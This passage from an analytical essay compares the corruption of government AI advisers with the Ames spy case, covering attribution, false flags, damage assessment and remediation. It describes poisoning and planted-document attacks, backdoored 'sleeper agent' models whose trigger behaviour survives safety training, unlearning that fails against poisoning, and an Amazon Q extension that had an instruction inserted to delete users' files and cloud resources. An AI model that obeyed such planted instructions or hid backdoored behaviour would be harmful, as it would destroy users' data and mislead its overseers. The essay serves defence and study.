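*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution in a way that fits cases like this. It treats attribution as a matter of degree, rather than something investigators either achieve or fail at. Technical specialists work out how an intrusion happened, other analysts reconstruct the wider operation and the attacker's profile, and senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one stage to the next, because investigators can settle a narrow technical point from a server log but can infer little from it about a government's motive.

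| Claim about the Pravda network | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Pravda sites and the Ukrainian-town sites share infrastructure | Server addresses, icon, page design | High |
| TigerWeb helped create and run the network | Archived logos, email address, company records | High, with separate confirmation by DFRLab |
| TigerWeb works for part of the Russian state | Resemblance to Inforos, pro-Kremlin content | A hypothesis for VIGINUM; the EU alleged a link to state policy |
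| The operator means to influence chatbots | Huge output for very few readers | Disputed |

An official who reads only that "France has attributed the Pravda network to Russia" could easily be as confident in the other three rows as in the first.

Rid and Buchanan also argue that "attribution is what states make of it". Governments put more effort into an investigation when the damage is greater, and may not investigate at all if they see none. The victim of a subtle influence operation may therefore never investigate it, because a slanted summary can do its damage without anyone noticing.

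### False flags

An attacker can also plant evidence against somebody else. Someone in another country can easily use Russian phrases and set up a server in Russia. A decade-old logo in a public archive is much harder to forge, because the forger would have had to start years before anyone cared about the sites. VIGINUM's case against TigerWeb is convincing largely because it includes evidence that would be this hard to forge.

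Even when investigators know who runs a site, a particular story on it can be a false flag. The Pravda sites automatically copy posts from channels on the messaging service Telegram, including one with only 474 subscribers, so a third state that controlled such a channel could use it to plant a false story. Investigators who traced an AI adviser's error to the pro-Russian site would correctly identify its operator but wrongly blame Moscow for writing the story. There is no evidence that this has happened.

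States can also hide behind people they do not formally employ. *Honing Cyber Attribution* suggests correcting false positives in technical evidence by asking how likely a particular state is to delegate such work to outsiders. This seems a sensible supplement, but a clever impostor would impersonate the state that everyone already suspects.

A clue pointing to one rival is weaker evidence if another rival could have forged it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government finds its AI adviser has repeated a falsehood. It thinks there is a 60% chance that rival A was responsible, a 30% chance that rival B was, and a 10% chance that it was an accident. It then finds a clue pointing to A. The clue would turn up 80% of the time if A were guilty, 40% of the time if B were guilty (because B might plant it), and 10% of the time after an accident. The chance that A did it rises to about 79%,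 and the chance that B did falls to about 20%. If B were good enough at forgery to leave the clue 80% of the time, the chance that A did it would rise only to about 66%, and the chance that B did would be about 33%. The clue would then almost rule out an accident, but A would still be exactly twice as likely as B, as it was before the government found the clue.

### Public accusations

Investigators did not publicly blame a state for corrupting a government's AI adviser in EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, the hijacking of Cline or the Chinese ship report, which are among the most relevant AI incidents. The EU's sanctions on TigerWeb come closest to an official accusation of this kind, but they concern propaganda sites aimed at the public, and the published reasons do not mention AI.

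A government that discovered such an attack might well keep it secret, whether to go on watching the attacker or to avoid admitting that its leaders had relied on false advice. A lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence about how often anyone has tried.

### Deterrence and the wrong rival

The threat of punishment deters a state only if the state expects its victim to identify it and act. A government that catches a spy can put the spy on trial, and it can expel foreign officers, as the United States did after Ames's arrest. But if it traces an AI adviser's false answer to an anonymous web page, it may have nobody to arrest and only a moderately confident guess about the sponsor.

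Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and have identified the sources of much significant cyber activity. But most of that experience comes from intrusions into computer networks, and someone can publish a false article without breaking into anything.

Naming the operator doesn't necessarily stop him, either. Shevchenko's five Pravda sites for Western countries began publishing in June 2023, VIGINUM exposed them in February 2024, and the EU imposed sanctions in July 2025. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that the network was still carrying material from sanctioned Russian outlets in April 2026. The two years between the sites' launch and the sanctions would also be far too long in a crisis where a commander has to decide that night.

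Under that kind of pressure, a government may blame whichever rival it already fears. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022) warn that disputes over public accusations have done growing harm to relations between China and the United States. A false accusation over an AI adviser could do more harm, because the two sides might already be close to fighting. A third state might even want that result. If such a state had planted the claim about the Chinese ship's cargo, Washington would have been preparing to board the ship because of that state's lie. If investigators then found a clue that seemed to lead to China, they could easily have blamed China, which was also a victim.

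A government can reduce this risk by matching its response to how sure it is of who was responsible. It can remove a false document and warn its allies without knowing who wrote it, and a private protest does little harm if it turns out to be wrong. Sanctions require better evidence, and military retaliation requires much better evidence. Protecting the adviser better also discourages all attackers, including those the government would never have identified.

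## Assessing the damage after discovery

After a government arrests a spy or deletes a false document, it still has to find out what harm the spy or document has already done. Intelligence services call this a damage assessment. It covers what the enemy learned and falsified, and which decisions the falsehoods affected. To assess the effect on decisions, investigators have to trace each false report to the people who read it and judge what they would have done without it.

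### Steps after a spy's arrest

The assessment of Aldrich Ames's spying is unusually informative because it had to cover deception as well as theft. CIA director James Woolsey ordered it on 10 March 1994, less than three weeks after the arrest. Woolsey (1994), in *Letter to Richard L. Haver from R. James Woolsey*, split the work into two phases because Ames still faced prosecution. Haver, a senior intelligence official, was first to list the classified information Ames might have seen, and later to assess the damage, including any harm to people who had relied on the resulting intelligence.

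An assessment of this kind has five main steps:

1. Reconstruct the spy's access. Investigators list what he could have seen in each job. This overstates what he passed on, but they can do it without trusting his memory or honesty. In Ames's case the list was long. During one assignment alone he gave the KGB a stack of documents 15 to 20 feet high.
2. Question the spy. He can say what he handed over and when, though he may lie or forget. Investigators can also ask the other side. The CIA sent a team to Moscow to speak to the Russian intelligence services after Ames's arrest, but it came back with nothing, according to a 1994 report to the U.S. Congress.
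3. List the sources and methods he exposed. The dates matter, because a source's reports may be sound up to the day the enemy learned about him.
4. Re-examine the reports that came from those sources after that date.
5. Find out who used the reports and for what.

The last two steps are the hardest. The CIA's *Meeting on Support to the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995), a January memorandum, describes how Haver's team went about them. The team asked the Defense Intelligence Agency and the armed services which sensitive reports on the Soviet Union, Russia and Eastern Europe had had a major effect on their programmes, policies or doctrine between January 1985 and February 1994. It would then study the case files of the sources Ames had betrayed for signs that somebody had tampered with their information after the betrayal. Finally, it would go back to the readers to ask what effect the suspect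 reports had had.

The team said it needed to know only about reports that the services had used and that had a major effect. This was a sensible way to reduce a huge amount of paper, but it would miss some kinds of influence. Twenty reports that each made an analyst slightly more worried about Soviet fighters might never appear on such a list. The method also depended on people remembering what had persuaded them up to ten years earlier. Finding the reports was awkward too, because, as someone at the meeting pointed out, a title is not always enough to identify one.

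### How Moscow used what Ames gave it

The team finished after about eighteen months. John Deutch (1995), in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, described three kinds of damage. Ames had exposed sources whom Moscow then executed, so Washington knew less about the Soviet Union at a crucial time. He had revealed how the CIA recruited and ran its sources, which made its work harder in other countries too. He had also enabled Moscow to send the United States carefully selected feed material through sources it controlled.

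Ames helped Moscow deceive the CIA convincingly by giving away the agency's methods for checking whether a source was genuine, details of American double-agent operations, and finished intelligence reports that showed what Washington already believed. Time's *The CIA* reported that his information helped Moscow set up at least half a dozen double agents, who passed on a mixture of real and false material.

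Haver's team had to decide which of the CIA's Soviet and Russian sources it could still believe. It sorted them into those Ames admitted betraying who had kept reporting, those he might have betrayed or helped Moscow to identify, and those who seemed to have escaped notice. The second group caused the most argument, because a source in it might have been loyal throughout, and rejecting his reports on suspicion alone would then have meant losing good intelligence.

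According to Deutch, the double agents probably aimed to influence what the Pentagon researched and bought. The suspect material tended to make the Soviet Union, and later Russia, look like a superpower with strong military research. That could be useful to Moscow because a rival that overestimates your weapons may treat you with more respect and may waste money countering them.

### Ninety-five reports without a proper warning

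CIA rules allowed officers to pass on information from a double agent as long as they clearly warned readers that the source was questionable. The most embarrassing finding was that officers had left out this warning or given an inadequate one in 95 of the roughly 900 relevant reports that Haver's team identified from 1985 to 1994. In Deutch's breakdown, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames*, 35 of the 95 came from sources the CIA knew to be double agents and 60 from sources it suspected.

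Deutch said three of the 95 went to the president. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had earlier put the number at 11. In the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports*, he said most of the 11 went to Ronald Reagan and George Bush, and at least one reached Bill Clinton shortly before he took office. The two men may have counted differently, but even by Deutch's lower count, material from sources under suspicion reached the president without a proper warning.

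Officers knew of doubts about the sources when they sent the reports. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the CIA had suspected some of its sources as early as 1986, when the Soviets were arresting and executing the people Ames had named, yet had done little to check whether the remaining sources were telling the truth. A few reports officers in the Soviet division, who edited incoming intelligence and described its source to readers, seem to have made most of the omissions. Officials first blamed one of them for 16 cases and later for 27. He argued that the material was still valuable and accurate. Some of it probably was, but the CIA could never be sure it had identified all the false material.

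Warnings also disappeared after reports had left the CIA. In 1993 the agency sent the Pentagon a report on Russian anti-aircraft weapons that clearly stated its doubts about the source. According to Time, Air Force officials thought the report would help them defend the $73 billion F-22 fighter programme, and they cut the warning from the summary they sent to Deutch, then a senior Pentagon official. Two years later he had to explain the affair to Congress. Assessors who looked only at the CIA's original would have concluded that Deutch had been properly warned.

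### Whether the reports changed policy

When the story broke, Specter said that the tainted reports had given Washington an inflated view of Soviet strength and might have led it to spend billions of dollars on unnecessary weapons. Larry Combest, his counterpart in the House, disagreed. He said there was no evidence that Moscow had passed false information, or that any single policy or purchase had resulted from it. He believed the material was genuine and that Moscow had sent it to build up its double agents' credentials.

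Deutch took a position between them. He said the reports could have influenced programmes costing billions, but that their effect on purchases ranged from negligible to "measurable but only on the margin". His team found no major case in which Moscow had manoeuvred American or NATO arms control negotiators into a concession they would not otherwise have made. But he told Congress that the controlled reporting "had a substantial role in shaping the debate", according to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996).

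Preliminary studies by the Defense and State Departments found that the reports had played no significant role in any decision on policy, doctrine or budgets. But both departments were judging their own conduct, and either would have been embarrassed to admit that a foreign spy service had fooled it. Specter and the committee's vice chairman, Bob Kerrey, complained that the CIA had not fully reviewed all the double agents' reports and that the State Department had taken no part in the CIA's survey of readers.

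The F-22 was the most expensive programme that the false reports were suspected of influencing, but the evidence that they did is weak. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spies' Lies* pointed out that its development began before Ames started spying. Donald Yockey, a former chief weapons buyer at the Pentagon, said military intelligence influenced him more than CIA reports did, and that he had been under pressure to cut spending. The false reports could still have helped protect the programme's budget later, which is apparently what the Air Force officials hoped when they removed the warning.

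Combest's argument overlooks one way that true reports can mislead. If Moscow released accurate documents about a promising missile but none about the projects it had cancelled, American analysts would overrate its research. He also set a very strict test by demanding one decision that the reports had caused. Large weapons programmes depend on many documents over many years, so a report can strengthen one side's case without being the reason it won.

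The double agents seem to have influenced what officials believed about Soviet weapons, but nobody has shown that they changed a major purchase or treaty. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought the full damage might never be known, which is discouraging given that the spy was in custody, the case files were available, and most of the people who had read the agents' reports were still alive.

### Deutch's remedies

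Deutch said his most urgent task was to "re-establish credibility with our consumers", meaning the officials who read the CIA's reports. He set up a review process for sensitive reports from human sources under the National Intelligence Council, so that readers could learn more about a source without interfering in operations. He also had analysts and counterintelligence officers help check sources from the start of each case, and told managers to reward the quality of recruitments over their number. A senior FBI officer headed the new National Counterintelligence Center.

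The CIA's inspector general, Frederick Hitz, recommended holding 12 officers responsible, but 11 had retired. Deutch reprimanded the one who remained, barred two others from working for the agency again, and gave four more reprimands or warnings. Hitz also wanted to hold the last three directors accountable. They wrote an angry letter insisting that nobody had told them the reports were tainted.

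### Preserving the evidence from an AI adviser

If a ministry discovers that somebody has corrupted its AI adviser, fixing it immediately could destroy much of the evidence. Before changing anything, technicians should save the model version, its settings and standing instructions, any notes in the adviser's memory, the questions officials asked, the documents it retrieved for each question, and its answers. They can then move officials to another system and keep the damaged one isolated.

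A government that rents a model from a supplier may not be able to do all of this. The supplier holds the weights and may retire the version, so the contract would need to require it to keep each version the government has used. For example, now that the Pentagon has changed models in Maven, anyone who wanted to rerun questions officers put to Claude during the Iran war would need Anthropic's help, unless somebody had kept a working copy.

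Investigators also need to find every other place the corruption reached. If the weights are poisoned, they need to find every office using the same version and every specialised model built by training it further. If a document was planted, they need to find the other search indexes and shared folders that hold it. Investigators similarly list the sources a spy exposed, but one model version may have thousands of users in several countries.

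Investigators then have to decide which answers to examine. They would do best to start with those given after the planted text arrived, on the subjects it concerned, before any others. If the trigger is a rare string and the logs are complete, this is easy because they can search for the string. A slant with no trigger could have affected any answer on the subject.

### Replaying old questions

Investigators can give an AI adviser the same question and the same file, once with the planted document and once without, and see whether the answer changes. They can repeat this test as often as they like. This is the greatest advantage an AI damage assessment has over a human one, because it provides direct evidence of what the adviser would have written without interference. Investigators had no comparable test for Ana Montes's part of the 1998 Cuba report, because she could not write it again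 as a loyal analyst.

However, the adviser's answers vary from one run to the next because the software normally picks each word partly at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real briefing left out a report of new ships at a port. Investigators rerun the question 100 times with the planted page and 100 times without it. The adviser omits the ships in 30 runs with the page and 10 without. If the page never prevents an omission, it caused about 20 of the 30 omissions, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that it caused the one in the real briefing.

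With 100 runs of each kind, that estimate is uncertain, and the real difference could easily be anywhere from 9 to 31 percentage points. More runs would narrow the range, but they can't establish what happened on the original occasion. Only the saved briefing shows that the ships were missing. The reruns help investigators judge how suspicious that omission is.

Rerunning every past question also produces false alarms. If investigators rerun 5,000 questions and their method wrongly flags 1% of the unaffected answers, they will have to check up to 50 false alarms by hand, along with the real differences.

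An answer depends on everything the model read, so a log that keeps the question but not the retrieved passages is of limited use. Repeating the search may not recover those passages, because a web page may have changed or the search program may now rank pages differently. The answer may also have depended on a file the user attached or a correction they made halfway through the conversation.

If the attacker used a planted document or a hidden instruction, investigators can easily get clean answers for comparison by removing it and running the same model again. Poisoning in a model's weights is harder to remove. Investigators could use an earlier version, but it may have been trained on the same poisoned pages. Another company's model may have been too, and it will disagree with the suspect model for many reasons unrelated to poisoning, including differences in tone, knowledge and caution.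 A copy retrained without the poisoned data would be the best comparison, but investigators would first have to find that data and then pay for the training.

Even a perfect replay shows only what the adviser would have written, not whether a commander believed the answer, had better information or had already made up his mind. Investigators would have to ask him, just as Haver's team sent questions to the Pentagon.

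### Removing planted behaviour from a model

Technicians can delete a poisoned document, but a planted behaviour is spread across weights that the model also uses for other tasks. A developer can try to train the behaviour away or use unlearning, a family of methods meant to make a model act as if it had never seen certain training examples. One common method adjusts the weights in the opposite direction from normal training on those examples, while continuing to train on good data so that the model keeps its other abilities.

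*Sleeper Agents* also showed that training can give false reassurance. In one test, the researchers found prompts that made their backdoored models misbehave without the real trigger, then trained the models not to respond that way. Afterwards, the models behaved well on those prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. In effect, the training had taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely. A developer who tested only those prompts would have thought the backdoor was gone.

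Unlearning has not done much better against poison. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several methods on image classifiers and language models, and the methods failed to remove the effects of various kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. A ministry would have a harder task than the researchers, who had planted the poison themselves and knew which examples to remove.

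*BEEAR* (2024), by Zeng and colleagues, reports more hopeful results with a method that does not require knowing the trigger. It searches for a change in the model's internal activations that brings out the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave properly despite that change. It cut the success rate of some backdoors from over 95% to under 1%, and that of another, which inserted harmful code, from 47% to zero. But the developer has to specify the unwanted behaviour, which is feasible for harmful code and much harder for an assessment that slightly understates the threat from a rival's navy.

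Ordinary further training mostly removed the slanted opinions that Graf and colleagues planted, but not the harmful command that Hu and colleagues planted. A developer therefore can't tell in advance whether more training will be enough, and can't easily test the result without the trigger. For an adviser that influences military decisions, replacing the model is safer than repairing it, provided the replacement did not learn from the same poisoned pages.

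### The Amazon Q extension

A small incident in July 2025 shows how repair works when the corruption is easy to see. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. An outsider exploited a misconfigured permission to add text to the extension's public source code, and Amazon included it in version 1.84.0. The text instructed an AI assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

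After security researchers raised the alarm, Amazon cancelled the credentials, removed the text, and replaced the affected version with a clean one, 1.85.0, telling users to upgrade. Amazon said in its security bulletin that the malicious code had reached users with the extension but had failed to run because of a syntax error. It also said that the incident had not affected any customer's resources. That assurance came from the company responsible for the mistake, but customers would have noticed and complained about mass deletion of files.

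The attacker had changed the software around the model rather than poisoning the model itself, so Amazon could identify the harmful text, the version that contained it and the dates when people could download it. Users only had to check their version number. If the attacker had instead told the assistant to recommend slightly less secure code, removing the instruction would have been just as quick, but users would also have had to review everything they had written with that version. Similarly, a headquarters that removed such an instruction from its AI adviser would still have to review the work it had based on the adviser's briefings.

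### Harm that survives removal

People keep using false information after they learn it was false. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports of a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. An official who has spent two years believing a port is quiet may likewise accept that one briefing was corrupt without reconsidering the plans, budgets and other opinions he based on it.

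A correction works better when it includes a replacement for the false information. Investigators who have replayed a question can send the official the clean answer beside the corrupted one. Haver's team usually had no accurate replacement to give the readers of the 95 reports, because Moscow had shot or imprisoned the people who could have provided it.

False statements also spread through copying. An analyst may paste a sentence from the adviser into an estimate, and a second office may quote the estimate without knowing that an AI model wrote the sentence. If the adviser later retrieves that estimate, it may treat its own mistake as independent confirmation. Deleting the original document leaves these copies in place. To be useful, a withdrawal notice would have to reach every document that repeats the claim, which is possible only if authors recorded where they got it. The Air Force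 summary illustrates the risk that people who find a claim convenient will leave out the part that weakens it.

Some of the corrupted text may also end up in training data. A ministry might well fine-tune its next model on its own past reports to teach it the house style, and this could pass the old falsehood on to a model that the attacker never touched.

Discovery also does harm, because it casts doubt on sound advice. About 800 of the 900 reports that Haver's team identified were not among the 95, but after October 1995 White House readers had reason to question all 900. Deutch worried about this more than about any particular false report. James Angleton's mole hunt had already shown how far such doubt can spread. If officials reject everything from an AI adviser because 2% of its answers were wrong, they also lose the 98% that were right and may miss a real warning.

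An office can limit this loss by telling readers exactly which answers were affected, such as those one version gave about one country between two dates, so that they can go on using the rest. Vague warnings do the most damage, and an enemy can issue those without corrupting anything. Before a crisis, a hostile service might leak a false claim that it had poisoned a rival's AI adviser. The rival's investigators could replay old questions and find nothing wrong, but they could not prove that no trigger existed, and a nervous commander might switch the adviser off.
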